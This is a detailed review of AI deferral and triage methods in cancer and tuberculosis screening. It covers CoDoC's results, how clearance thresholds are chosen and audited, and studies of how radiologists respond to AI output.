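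Some of the other British results depend on a generous statistical margin. Dvijotham and colleagues counted CoDoC as "non-inferior" on a measure if it was no more than 5 percentage points worse. For example, they report that another version of CoDoC had 3.4 points higher sensitivity than double reading, with non-inferior specificity. Its specificity was 95.1%, against 96.1% for double reading, so false positives rose by about a quarter. In the test data, it found 14 more cancers and recalled around 250 more healthy women. Many programmes would accept that trade-off, but calling the specificity "non-inferior" hides it.

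The same problem affects the most striking claim about workload. In the second row of the table, CoDoC defers to one reader instead of two and needs only 15% of one reader's work. Its specificity was 0.4 points higher than that of historical double reading, but its sensitivity was 3.2 points lower, which means it found about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers. Dvijotham and colleagues still consider its accuracy superior. The first row is much better evidence for CoDoC, because there it did at least as well as double reading on both measures.

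### American data and new readers

The NYU test used an AI system from different developers and 7,074 examinations. CoDoC cut the recall rate from 159 to 88 per 1,000 without lowering the number of cancers found. The gain in specificity is well established because it is based on thousands of healthy women. The sensitivity figure is much less certain because only about 30 of the examinations were of women with cancer. CoDoC and the clinicians each missed one of these cases, giving both a sensitivity of 96.7%. The follow-up of 120 days was also too short to catch most interval cancers, which partly explains why the American readers appear so much more sensitive than the British ones.

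The community screening centre was a harder test because the AI had not trained on its population and did noticeably worse there. Women at this centre were screened every year, and the single reader could also consult tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. The test set had 8,981 cases, 174 of them with cancer, a higher share than is normal in American screening. CoDoC still beat both the reader and the AI. It could reduce recalls from 127 to 96 per 1,000 at the same cancer detection rate or, tuned differently, raise sensitivity by 6.9 points over the reader. The 95% confidence interval for that gain in sensitivity was 0.4 to 13.2 points, so the gain could be trivial or very large.

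The AI was new to the population, but the team fitted a fresh deferral rule to 8,783 cases from the same centre. The test therefore shows only that local tuning can compensate for some of an AI's weakness in a new place. A rule carried over unchanged from another country might do much worse.

Dvijotham and colleagues also report an improvement over both the reader and the AI after tuning on just 40 local cases. However, 40 randomly chosen cases from this centre would contain fewer than one cancer on average. A centre tuning on so few cases would presumably have to select known cancers, and it would need follow-up data to identify them.

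The other common worry is that the rule might suit only the readers whose decisions it learned from. The team checked this separately on cases from each British reader who was absent from the tuning data. CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every one of them, with average gains of 5.4 points in sensitivity and 0.9 in specificity. This makes a pooled rule look safer than theory might suggest, at least among readers trained in the same national programme. The gains also held to varying degrees across age groups and levels of breast density (discussed in the section on differences between patient groups). In all these tests, however, the readers had worked as usual, unaware of any AI, so the results don't show whether they would read deferred cases the same way.

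Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) also report 11% fewer false positives and 93% less clinician workload in lung cancer screening by computed tomography, in *Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians*, an alternative abstract of the same work. The preprint has no lung results, so there is little besides these two figures by which to judge the finding.

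### Tuberculosis screening with five commercial systems

The tuberculosis experiment tested whether CoDoC works with commercial products. The data came from 23,954 people aged 15 or over who attended three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, between 2014 and 2016. Each person had a chest radiograph and an Xpert test, which looks for the genetic material of tuberculosis bacteria in sputum. The Xpert result served as the true diagnosis. Half of the cases were used for tuning and half for testing.

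In this workflow, a suspicious radiograph leads to an Xpert test, so a false positive uses up a test cartridge. For each of five AI systems, CoDoC decided whether the AI or a radiologist should judge a radiograph. The radiologists had a sensitivity of 89.4% and a specificity of 62.4%. The table again gives sensitivity and then specificity, in percent.

| AI system | AI alone | CoDoC | CoDoC superior to AI alone? |
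|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer 1 | 90.9 / 65.6 | 90.5 / 68.3 | Yes |
| Manufacturer 2 | 89.5 / 62.5 | 89.3 / 64.2 | Yes |
| Manufacturer 3 | 89.7 / 62.7 | 89.2 / 67.7 | Yes |
| Manufacturer 4 | 91.9 / 67.9 | 90.6 / 70.8 | No |
| Manufacturer 5 | 92.8 / 69.1 | 91.8 / 71.7 | No |

In the published paper, CoDoC reduced false positives by 5–15% for the first three systems at the same false-negative rate. This required one radiologist read for every three or four people. Centres would have avoided about 6% more Xpert tests on average, which is useful where money is tight, but the benefit is much smaller than in breast screening.

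The last two rows don't clearly show a gain, because specificity rises by 2.9 and 2.6 points while sensitivity falls by 1.3 and 1.0 points. Raising any AI's threshold can produce that kind of trade-off without a radiologist. CoDoC adds something only if it beats every result the AI could reach by changing its own threshold.

### Testing whether there is anything to gain

CoDoC may have missed a better rule because it had too little data or its form was too simple, or there may have been no rule based only on the AI's score that could have helped. To distinguish between these explanations, Dvijotham and colleagues deliberately gave the method an unfair advantage.

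They let the rule defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores, so it could follow almost any pattern. They then fitted it to the test set, the same cases used to measure its performance. Such a rule is useless in practice because it was fitted using the answers, but its performance is a good estimate of the best that any deferral rule based on these scores could achieve on these cases. A rule fitted without those answers should do worse.

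For the systems from manufacturers 4 and 5, even this rule gained almost nothing over the AI alone, so more tuning data could not have helped CoDoC much there. For the other three systems, the upper limit was visibly better than the AI alone, and CoDoC achieved part of that improvement.

This is arguably the paper's most important finding, though the favourable headlines easily obscure it. It means that a hospital has to measure whether its own AI and readers complement each other, because this can't be inferred from how accurate each is. Systems 2 and 3 were both about as accurate as the radiologists, but CoDoC gained nearly three times as much specificity with system 3 as with system 2. Systems 4 and 5 were clearly better than the radiologists, which left less for the radiologists to correct. They could still have added something if they had been reliable on cases with the scores where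 the AI was not.

A theoretical result supports checking first. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg proved that any fixed rule for combining two well-calibrated predictors will in some situations do worse than the less accurate of the two, unless the rule practically always follows the same one. A hospital therefore can't assume that adding a human to an AI by a sensible-looking rule will do no harm.

The test covers only rules that use the AI's score, so a rule that also considered the image or the patient's history might find complementarity that CoDoC can't. A negative result is also more convincing than a positive one, because a rule fitted to the test set will exploit chance patterns. A small gap between the rule and the AI is therefore strong evidence that there is little to gain, while a large gap may be partly due to chance. In Dhaka, a negative result is an argument for letting the AI decide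 every case rather than returning the cases to humans. That argument is based on tuberculosis alone, and a radiologist might notice other lung diseases that these AI systems do not check for.

### After 2023

The team released CoDoC's code so that others could repeat the experiments. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, reproduces the repository's disclaimer, which rules out any clinical use. The catalogue showed no changes to the code between July 2023 and August 2024. A November 2026 survey, *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, still describes CoDoC by its original tests on breast cancer and tuberculosis.

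Related methods have had mixed results in tests. As described above, Sun and colleagues found that ordinary two-option deferral did no better than the AI alone on real radiologists' readings, but their rule learned from different inputs. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two learned deferral methods with five that defer when a measure of the AI's uncertainty is high. The study used about 101,000 photographs of the retina, of which 3% showed glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve. If a rule works well, the AI's accuracy on the cases it keeps should rise as more cases are deferred to humans. With both learned methods, accuracy rose at first and then fell, for one of them after only about 15% of images had been deferred. One method had learned to defer mainly images with glaucoma, whether or not the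 AI was good at classifying them. Several of the uncertainty-based methods did better, especially after the researchers blurred the images or added noise.

Wundram and Baumgartner did not test CoDoC, and their comparison included no human readers, so it provides no evidence about complementarity. It lends some support to CoDoC's reliance on the score and little else. But thresholds on such measures need care, because the AI models were so overconfident that tiny changes in a threshold sometimes caused a sudden jump in the number of deferred images.

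Google's later studies in the British National Health Service (NHS) divided the work differently, with a mammography AI replacing the second reader so that a human still read every examination. Xi and Golden (2026) describe these studies in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* and say that the AI's effectiveness in prospective clinical practice has yet to be proved.

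One of these studies is still relevant to CoDoC because it tested a successor to the AI model behind CoDoC's British results. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran the system on live cases at 12 London sites without letting it affect care. They had set its thresholds using images from around 2016. On the new cases, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, they reset the thresholds based on the recall rate because they did not yet know who had cancer.

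A shift like this would be harder to handle with CoDoC, which has two thresholds and a comparison with human readers to keep up to date. If scores drift upwards, some healthy women move from clearance to human reading, and others from human reading to automatic recall. A service would notice the extra recalls quickly. If scores drift downwards, cancers can fall into the cleared range, where errors are discovered much later. The service would also have to wait for true diagnoses before it could refit the rule properly.

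## How the clearance threshold is chosen and checked

The cut-offs in the theory above apply to real risks of cancer, which an AI system's scores may not match. Mirai, an open-source AI model, scores mammograms between 0 and 1 for the risk of breast cancer within a year. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues ran it on 114,229 screening mammograms from one American centre for *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (2026). Only 0.24% of the examinations with scores between 0.04 and 0.05 were followed by a cancer diagnosis within a year, about a twentieth of what the scores suggest. A programme therefore has to find its threshold by trying different values on past cases with known outcomes.

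### Four rules on the same mammograms

A programme can set the threshold by fixing the sensitivity the AI must reach, requiring no more errors than human readers make, fixing the share of the workload to remove, or assigning explicit weights to errors and reads. The table compares these rules, and a common statistical default called Youden's index, on the same examinations, using the counts Bernstein and colleagues published for every threshold. The data include 864 cancers.

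| Rule | Threshold | Examinations cleared | Cancers cleared | Of these, cancers the radiologists had recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI sensitivity of at least 99% | 0.02 | 10% | 3 | 2 |
| Lowest total cost (read 1, false recall 20, miss 2,000) | 0.04 | 29% | 31 | 18 |
| No net increase in misses, if readers find 30% of the cancers they used to miss | 0.05 | 36% | 49 | 30 |
| Half of the workload removed | 0.08 | 50% | 98 | 56 |
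| Youden's index | 0.20 | 75% | 223 | 141 |

A sensitivity target limits the share of cancers the AI clears, but doesn't guarantee how much work the AI will save. In *A deep learning algorithm for reducing false positives in screening mammography*, Pedemonte, Tsue and colleagues (2022) aimed for 99% sensitivity and set one threshold using data from a St Louis hospital and a British image collection. On new cases from those two sources, the AI cleared 41.6% and 36.8% of examinations. At an American screening company that had contributed no data to development, it cleared only 19.5%. Across all three sources, it cleared two cancers that radiologists had found.

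A threshold may also miss its sensitivity target on new cases. In *TRUST*, Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) set thresholds on a fifth of their cases from a Newfoundland screening programme. That fifth included 30 cancers, so a threshold could reach 98% sensitivity only by missing none, and its position depended on the single lowest-scoring cancer. On the remaining cases, their baseline model missed both the 98% target and a 95% target. A model trained with an extra penalty for cancers that scored near the threshold met both. On a second dataset, this model cleared twice as many cases as the baseline at the 98% target, although its area under the ROC curve (AUC), a measure of overall accuracy, was slightly lower. AUC is therefore a poor guide to how many cases an AI can safely clear.

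Anyone who sets a threshold to match human error rates must choose which errors to match. In the experiment in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, the AI flagged examinations that scored at least 40 out of 100, a threshold chosen to match the average radiologist's specificity. This makes sense for an AI that acts as one of the readers, but it would be reckless as a clearance threshold, because the AI would clear the great majority of screening examinations without a human reader.

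The natural requirement for clearance is that missed cancers do not increase. A simulation of normal triage can almost never meet it, because clearing examinations can lose cancers that radiologists found but cannot add new detections. Bernstein and colleagues therefore assume that radiologists would read the remaining examinations better, since there would be fewer of them and a higher proportion would show cancer. If radiologists found 30% of the cancers they had previously missed among these examinations, the AI could clear 36% of all examinations without a net loss. At 10% it could clear about 21%, and at 70% about 53%. Bernstein and colleagues stress that the true figure is unknown, so the number of missed cancers expected under this rule depends on a guess about how much radiologists would improve.

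A threshold chosen to meet a workload target does not limit the number of missed cancers. The same can be true of a threshold based on score bands. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* summarises a trial in which an AI system sorted examinations into ten risk categories and cleared the lowest seven. If each category holds about a tenth of examinations, this rule clears about 70% of them. Clearing a fixed share has the advantage that the threshold adjusts automatically if all scores drift up or down together. But if cancer becomes more common, the AI will still clear the same share of women.

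When the weights are explicit, the best threshold depends heavily on them. If a missed cancer counts as 4,000 reads instead of 2,000, the best threshold for the American data falls to 0.02 and the AI clears 10%. If it counts as 1,000, the AI clears 53%. Maximising Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) sets a weight implicitly, as a λ of 0.5 does in CoDoC. In the American data, a missed cancer then counts as only 131 unnecessary reads.

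Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, took their weights from radiologists' behaviour. Most of the team worked at the US Food and Drug Administration. They assumed that experienced readers already strike the best balance between finding cancers and recalling healthy women. On that assumption, finding a cancer is worth 162 avoided false recalls in the United States and 111 in European double reading. They then scored each workflow by

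detection rate − recall rate / (1 + relative value of finding a cancer)

Both rates are available without following up women who were not recalled. Bernstein and colleagues object that such values are hard to define and justify. The assumption is also somewhat circular, because it treats current practice as optimal in order to judge a change to it.

Applied to Norwegian data, the formula gives the equivalent of 5.83 detected cancers per 1,000 examinations for double reading, and 5.74, 5.66 and 5.21 if the AI clears 30%, 50% or 70%. The formula leaves out reading time, but the losses can be compared with the reads saved. Clearing the first 30% saves 600 reads per 1,000 examinations and loses the equivalent of 0.09 detected cancers, or one cancer per 6,700 reads saved. Going from 30% to 50% loses one per 5,000 reads saved, and going from 50% to 70% loses one per 900. A programme that considers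 one missed cancer as bad as 2,000 extra reads should therefore prefer 50% to 70%, even though clearing 70% still looks slightly better than clearing nothing.

### A low score and a certain score

All of these rules use only the score. *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (Verboom et al., 2025) adds a second number that estimates how uncertain the AI is. In RSNA's press release for the study, *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), Verboom explains that deep neural networks are often overconfident, so the score alone can be a poor guide to the AI's certainty.

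The study used 41,469 examinations of 15,522 women from a Dutch screening unit, with 332 cancers found at screening and 34 interval cancers. The team used half of the data to set the thresholds and half to test them. The summary *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* describes an AI that finds suspicious regions, gives each a probability of malignancy, and combines the results into an examination score from 1 to 100. If the AI's uncertainty is above a threshold, two radiologists read the examination whatever its score. Otherwise the score alone determines whether the woman is recalled or cleared. The team looked for the uncertainty and score thresholds that sent the fewest examinations to radiologists while keeping detection at least as high, and recall no higher, than in double reading.

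They compared eight measures of uncertainty. Some used Monte Carlo dropout, in which the network assesses the same image many times with random parts switched off, so that the variation in its answers indicates how unsure it is. Others used only the network's ordinary output. The best measure was the entropy of the mean score of the most suspicious region. If p is that mean score, expressed as a probability, the entropy is

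−p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and peaks at 1 when p is 0.5. A mean score of 0.05 gives an entropy of 0.29, and a mean of 0.3 gives 0.88. Entropy doesn't reflect how much individual scores vary around the mean, so a region that scores 0.5 every time has the same entropy as one that alternates between 0.1 and 0.9.

One of the Dutch cases shows that a low score can still be uncertain. A 67-year-old woman with cancer had an examination score of 40, low enough for the AI to clear her on the score alone. But the uncertainty was 0.86, so her examination would have gone to radiologists, and both original readers had flagged it. Another woman, aged 52, had a score of 30 and an uncertainty of 0.57, which counted as certain. Hers was the only cancer found at screening that the new workflow would have missed. It was confined to the milk ducts, and the first of her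 two radiologists had also judged the breast normal.

With this measure, radiologists read 61.9% of the examinations. The cancer detection rate was 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7 for double reading, and the recall rate was 23.7 per 1,000, compared with 23.9. The AI's AUC was 0.96 on the examinations it was certain about and 0.87 on the others. Cancer was about as common in the certain group (9.8 per 1,000) as in the uncertain one (8.6), because the AI is certain about many obvious cancers as well as many healthy women. The AI alone decided 19% of all recalls. Verboom suggests that radiologists could review these recalls too, since most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram.

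When the team ignored uncertainty and had the AI clear only the lowest scores, radiologists had to read 91.1% of examinations to maintain detection and recall. This comparison somewhat favors the uncertainty measure, because only the uncertainty-based workflow also lets the AI recall women, and the cancers it finds that way can make up for those it clears. A fairer comparison would have used two thresholds on the score, as Leibig and colleagues did. Since the entropy depends only on the mean score of one region, two well-chosen thresholds on that mean might achieve much of the same gain.

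The method measures uncertainty only about the regions the AI has found, so a cancer that the AI never marks adds no uncertainty. All the images came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines. Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the method should work in other countries but that the numbers would differ.

### How many cases a safety claim needs

Suppose an AI clears n cases and complete follow-up finds no disease in any of them. If the true miss rate among cleared cases were r, the probability of this result would be (1 − r)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of r that makes this probability 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/n. Showing that the AI misses disease in fewer than 0.1 per 1,000 cleared cases therefore takes about 30,000 cleared cases with no misses.

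With one miss, the required number of cleared cases rises to about 47,000, and with two to about 63,000. Even a system with a true miss rate of half the limit, 0.05 per 1,000, has only a 22% chance of clearing 30,000 cases without a miss. The total number of examinations must be larger, because the AI clears only some of them. In the study by Pedemonte and colleagues, reaching 30,000 cleared cases would require about 72,000 examinations at one American site and 154,000 at the other.

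Existing studies fall far short of this standard. In the Dutch test data, the AI cleared about 7,800 examinations, including one with a cancer that double reading had found. This puts the upper bound on such misses at about 0.6 per 1,000 cleared examinations, not counting cancers that the radiologists also missed. Mirai would fail outright even at a threshold of 0.02, where it cleared 3 cancers among 11,287 examinations, or 0.27 per 1,000.

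Shafie and colleagues used the Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact version of the calculation, at the stricter 99% level. For their best result in Newfoundland, the bound was 7 cancers per 1,000 cleared cases. Their data contained far more cancer than ordinary screening does, so the AI did sort cases usefully. But the bound is higher than the cancer rate among all women screened in Norway, so it would not be reassuring there.

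The calculation also depends on how researchers collect the data. They must choose the threshold on different cases from those they use to check it, because a threshold set just below the lowest-scoring known cancer will miss no cancers among the cases used to set it. Each case should come from a different patient, and several images from one examination count as one case. Follow-up must last long enough to reveal cancers that the screen did not find. In the retrospective part of their British study, Kelly and colleagues recorded 2,001 cancers within 39 months of a screen, and the screen itself had found 876 of them. Without follow-up, the other 1,125 women would have counted as healthy.

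### Why a threshold may not transfer

A threshold can stop working at a new site even if the AI ranks cases as well as before. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged, but a fixed threshold would then clear many more cancers. In *MammoSeek* (2026), a public mammography classifier kept its AUC on an outside dataset, but at the threshold chosen on the development data it flagged only 24% of suspicious breasts.

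One reason for such shifts is that manufacturers process images differently. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* compares four manufacturers. Hologic's images emphasise sharp features the most, and Siemens's emphasise soft ones. Even two models from the same manufacturer can differ. Kelly and colleagues found that their AI would have recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one.

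Software updates are a less visible risk. An upgrade to a mammography machine's image processing can suddenly change the AI's scores, even though the machine looks the same and the AI has not changed. Updates to the AI can also change the scores. In a Moscow study by Pamova, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*, two of the three AI services went through several versions in about two and a half years.

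The miss rate among cleared cases depends on how common the disease is, even when the scores don't shift. In the invented table in the first section, the AI cleared 5% of cancers and about half of healthy women, which gave a miss rate of 0.6 per 1,000 cleared cases. If cancer were twice as common, the same threshold would have the same sensitivity but a miss rate of 1.2 per 1,000. A service with a limit on the miss rate would have to lower the threshold.

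### Recalibration and continuing audit

In the London trial described above, the AI at first recalled far too many women, although its AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 on both the old and the new images. Kelly and colleagues attribute the excess recalls partly to newer machines and partly to changes in the women screened and in how the human readers worked. They reset the thresholds to keep the AI's recall rate within 2 percentage points of the first reader's. One service met this goal, with the AI recalling 6.7% of women and the first reader 4.7%. At the other, the AI still recalled 10%, against 4.7% for the first reader.

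For autonomous clearance, the equivalent quick check is the share of examinations the AI clears. A service can adjust the threshold until this share matches the validation study's, without waiting for diagnoses. This assumes that local women have the same mix of risks as the women in the study. Enough local cases with known outcomes would be better evidence. Shafie and colleagues took a model trained on American and Australian images and reset only its threshold on Newfoundland cases. It then met both sensitivity targets on the remaining Newfoundland cases, but their baseline model still missed the 98% target. A new threshold can correct a shift in the scores, but not a loss in the AI's ability to tell cancers from healthy breasts. Kelly and colleagues expect that large changes in imaging may require retraining.

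After launch, radiologists can audit the AI by reading a random sample of the cases it cleared, but the sample is likely to contain too few cancers to reliably detect a change in the miss rate. Suppose an AI clears 50,000 examinations a year with a miss rate of 0.6 per 1,000, and radiologists read 5% of them. The 2,500 audited examinations would contain one or two cancers, some of which the radiologists would miss. If the miss rate doubled, there would be about three, and the service couldn't distinguish the increase from chance. Matching all 50,000 examinations to a cancer registry would reveal the change, with about 60 cancers instead of 30, but only after two or three years.

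An audit finds more cancers per read if it concentrates on scores just below the threshold. With Mirai, cancer was about nine times as common among examinations scored between 0.04 and 0.05 as among those scored below 0.02. Some examinations must still be chosen at random, because a new fault could give obvious cancers very low scores.

Tracking the scores separately for each machine and software version is likely to give the earliest warning of drift. Kelly and colleagues saw large swings from week to week, so a small drift could go unnoticed for some time. Planned upgrades are easier to manage because the service knows the date and can send every examination from the upgraded machine to human readers until it has checked the new scores.

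## Experiments on readers who see AI output or AI-sorted cases

Readers of deferred cases usually learn something about the AI's result, even if only that the AI did not clear the case. How well dividing the cases shields these readers from the AI's influence depends on what they learn and when.

### What each design reveals to the reader

| Design | What the reader knows at first look | What the reader may learn later |
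|---|---|---|
| Normal triage, score hidden | The AI did not score the case as confidently normal | Nothing |
| Decision referral, score hidden | The AI was not confident either way | Nothing |
| AI support | The AI's score and the places it marked | Nothing more |
| AI support after an unaided look, as in MASAI | No AI marks | The AI's marks |
| Alert, as in the Scottish evaluation | Nothing from the AI | That the AI disagrees with a decision not to recall |

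When the AI score is hidden, normal triage can only raise a reader's suspicion. An unnecessary deferral may lead to a false recall, but it gives the reader no reason to dismiss a cancer. The hint from decision referral is more ambiguous, because a reader who notices a fairly suspicious mass also knows that the AI did not score it high enough for automatic recall, which might wrongly reassure her.

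AI support shows readers the most AI output and can mislead them in both directions. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who notices faint spikes at the edge of a lesion, sees a low AI score and reports the lesion as benign. In MASAI, readers had to look at each mammogram before seeing the AI's marks. This lets them form their own opinion first, but they can still abandon it. An alert that appears only after a decision not to recall is safer in this respect, because it can add recalls but can't remove any.

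### A reading list in which half the women have cancer

In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand tested how visible AI output and a list full of cancers each affect readers. They used mammograms from 758 women screened at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden between 2010 and 2013. Half of the women received a cancer diagnosis within two years, and the other half stayed healthy.

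Three breast radiologists repeated the full double reading. Two of them shared the first reads, the third did all the second reads, and two of the three discussed every examination that either reader had flagged. Nobody told them how common cancer was. After a six-week break, they read the same mammograms again with an AI score from 0 to 100 and marks on suspicious areas.

| Reading | Cancers found, of 379 | Healthy women recalled, of 379 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
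|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 232 | 6 | 61% | 98% |
| Cancer-rich list, without AI | 307 | 124 | 81% | 67% |
| Cancer-rich list, with AI | 284 | 53 | 75% | 86% |
| AI alone (flags, not recalls) | 261 | 15 | 69% | 96% |

The first two rows show the effect of prevalence. Without AI, the study radiologists found 75 more cancers than the original readers and recalled 118 more healthy women. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually realised how common cancer was and unconsciously lowered their threshold for recall.

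The two readings differed in more than prevalence. The original readers were other radiologists, who could consult earlier mammograms, biopsy history and reported symptoms. Without earlier images, a radiologist can't see that a suspicious shadow has been unchanged for years, so some of the extra false recalls probably have nothing to do with prevalence. Readers may also recall more freely in an experiment because a false recall doesn't send a real woman for a biopsy.

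Cancer was far more common in the Swedish experiment's list than it would be in any real division of cases. Even an AI that cleared 70% of examinations could raise the prevalence only a little more than threefold. Suppose a kind of shadow is five times as common in women with cancer as in healthy women. In ordinary screening, where about 0.6% of women have cancer, a woman with such a shadow has a 3% chance of cancer. Her chance is about 5% among the deferred examinations in the first section's invented table, where the prevalence is 1.1%. In the Swedish experiment it would have been 83%. Compared with ordinary screening, a sensible radiologist should recall slightly more women from a deferred list and many more from the experimental one.

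The experiment is still the best test here of Bernstein and colleagues' assumption that radiologists would find some of the cancers they used to miss once the AI had removed the easy normal cases. The original readers had missed 147 cancers, and the net gain of 75 is about half of that. This is well above the 30% that would have let the AI clear 36% of the American examinations without a net loss. But no programme would accept the extra recalls. For every 1,000 women screened at ordinary prevalence, reading to the same standard would find about 1.2 more cancers and recall about 310 more healthy women.

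### What the AI's output changed

The second and third rows of the table differ in whether the radiologists saw the AI's output. With it, they missed 39 cancers they had found without it and found 16 they had missed, a net loss of 23. They also recalled 71 fewer healthy women. Small tumours suffered most: detection of invasive cancers up to 15 mm fell from 134 to 119, and of larger ones from 134 to 128. The average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds. (PRAIM, a German study covered under "Prospective studies in breast screening", recorded reading times for examinations that the AI had tagged as normal.)

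The first and second readers together dropped 168 flags after seeing the AI's output and added only six. Of the dropped flags, 57 were for women with cancer. Drops outnumbered additions partly because the readers had flagged 59% of examinations and the AI 36%, so in most disagreements the reader could only keep or drop a flag. Nearly all the dropped flags were for lesions the reader had rated 3 on the five-point scale, and readers rarely dropped a flag on a lesion they had rated 4 or 5.

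The readers also seldom changed their minds about calcifications, tiny deposits of calcium that can be a sign of cancer. Of the 17 calcification flags they dropped, 12 were on cancers, compared with only 10 of 46 for architectural distortion, a disturbed pattern in the breast tissue. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the AI's "normal" is more reliable for some signs than for others, and that the readers couldn't tell which.

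Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish between two effects of AI output. It can move readers towards the AI's balance between misses and false alarms, or it can cause additional errors of any kind because readers believe it when it is wrong. Moving the balance may be desirable, and it seems to explain most of the change here, since both sensitivity and specificity ended up between those of the unaided readers and the AI. The design leaves some doubt because the AI session always came second. Three radiologists are also too few to represent the profession, and two of them co-wrote the study.

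A study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues measured the additional errors more directly. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues report that wrong AI information caused radiologists in that study to miss 16% of cancers. This result and the much larger effect that Dratsch and colleagues found are good reason not to count on readers to catch every wrong "normal" the AI shows them.

### Correcting an AI and correcting a colleague

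However, readers do not always follow the AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) studied four radiologists who made the final decisions after seeing a first reader's marks. The first reader was either an AI system or one of five other radiologists. The mammograms came from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer.

For each second reader, the researchers randomly assigned half of the women to an AI first reader and half to a human one. In a separate random split, they told the second reader in half of the cases whether the AI or a human had read first. All marks looked the same, so the second reader could not tell from their appearance whether the AI had made them.

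The first readers raised 394 false alarms and missed 52 cancers, counting each breast separately in each reading. The second readers removed 193 of the false alarms and found 20 of the missed cancers. They also raised 55 new false alarms and dismissed 13 cancers that the first reader had marked correctly, and all 13 marks came from the AI.

Final decisions had a sensitivity of 90.7% and a specificity of 83.6% when the first reader was human, compared with 85.2% and 79.5% when it was the AI. The AI's first reads had a specificity of only 71.5%, against an average of 84.5% for the radiologists, so Sossavi and colleagues also compared cases in which the AI and the human had been equally right or wrong. In these cases, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after the AI, which they interpret as a sign that readers scrutinized AI opinions more closely.

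A simpler explanation is that the AI's mistakes were easier to spot. Its false alarms included large benign calcifications, which second readers corrected 63% of the time. They corrected only 21% of false alarms on benign masses, which look more like cancer. The comparison accounts for whether the first reader was wrong, but not for how obvious the mistake was.

Second readers corrected an error in 19.1% of cases when they knew who had read the case first and in 13.6% when they did not. The difference supports telling readers where a mark comes from. It is weaker evidence that readers distrust AI, because both figures combine cases read first by AI with cases read first by humans.

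### How radiologists treated AI flags in ScreenTrustCAD

Real screening offers clearer evidence that radiologists discount what the AI flags. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial of 54,991 women that ran from April 2021 to June 2022, sent a mammogram to a consensus discussion if the AI or either of two radiologists flagged it. About 5,500 women reached this stage. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the results of a later analysis by Dembrower and colleagues.

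| Who flagged the mammogram | Share recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

Radiologists recalled women about three times as often when only a colleague had flagged them as when only the AI had, but the women recalled after an AI-only flag were over six times as likely to have cancer. Multiplying the two columns gives about 1.0 cancers found per 100 discussions for AI-only flags and 0.5 for flags from one radiologist. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports a smaller gap for invasive cancers alone, which were found in 13% of women recalled after an AI-only flag and 3.07% of those recalled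 after a flag from one radiologist.

We can't tell from these figures whether radiologists recalled too few of the AI-flagged women or correctly dismissed all but the few convincing cases. Dembrower and colleagues point out that the AI may flag signs that are less obvious to a human. Counting interval cancers among the women who were not recalled would settle the question, but the analysis was done too early to include them.

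An alert works only if radiologists act on it, and the Swedish readers seldom acted on an AI flag when no colleague had also flagged the case. Decision referral avoids this problem for the most suspicious cases because the AI recalls those women directly.

### The argument for separate roles

Radiologists sometimes follow the AI when it is wrong and sometimes ignore it when it is right. In a 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard University and Eric Topol of Scripps Research concluded that AI and radiologists should do separate work. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'* quotes them as saying that merging the two efforts into one process can lead to both automation bias and automation neglect, the tendency to give AI findings too little weight.

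RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes three models proposed by Rajpurkar and Topol. In the first, the AI prepares the clinical background before the radiologist interprets the images. In the second, the radiologist interprets the images and the AI then writes the report. In the third, called case allocation, the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest. For example, an AI could clear normal results and pass on the abnormal ones. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that case allocation is the most promising approach. He and Topol want pilot programmes to test the models before wider use.

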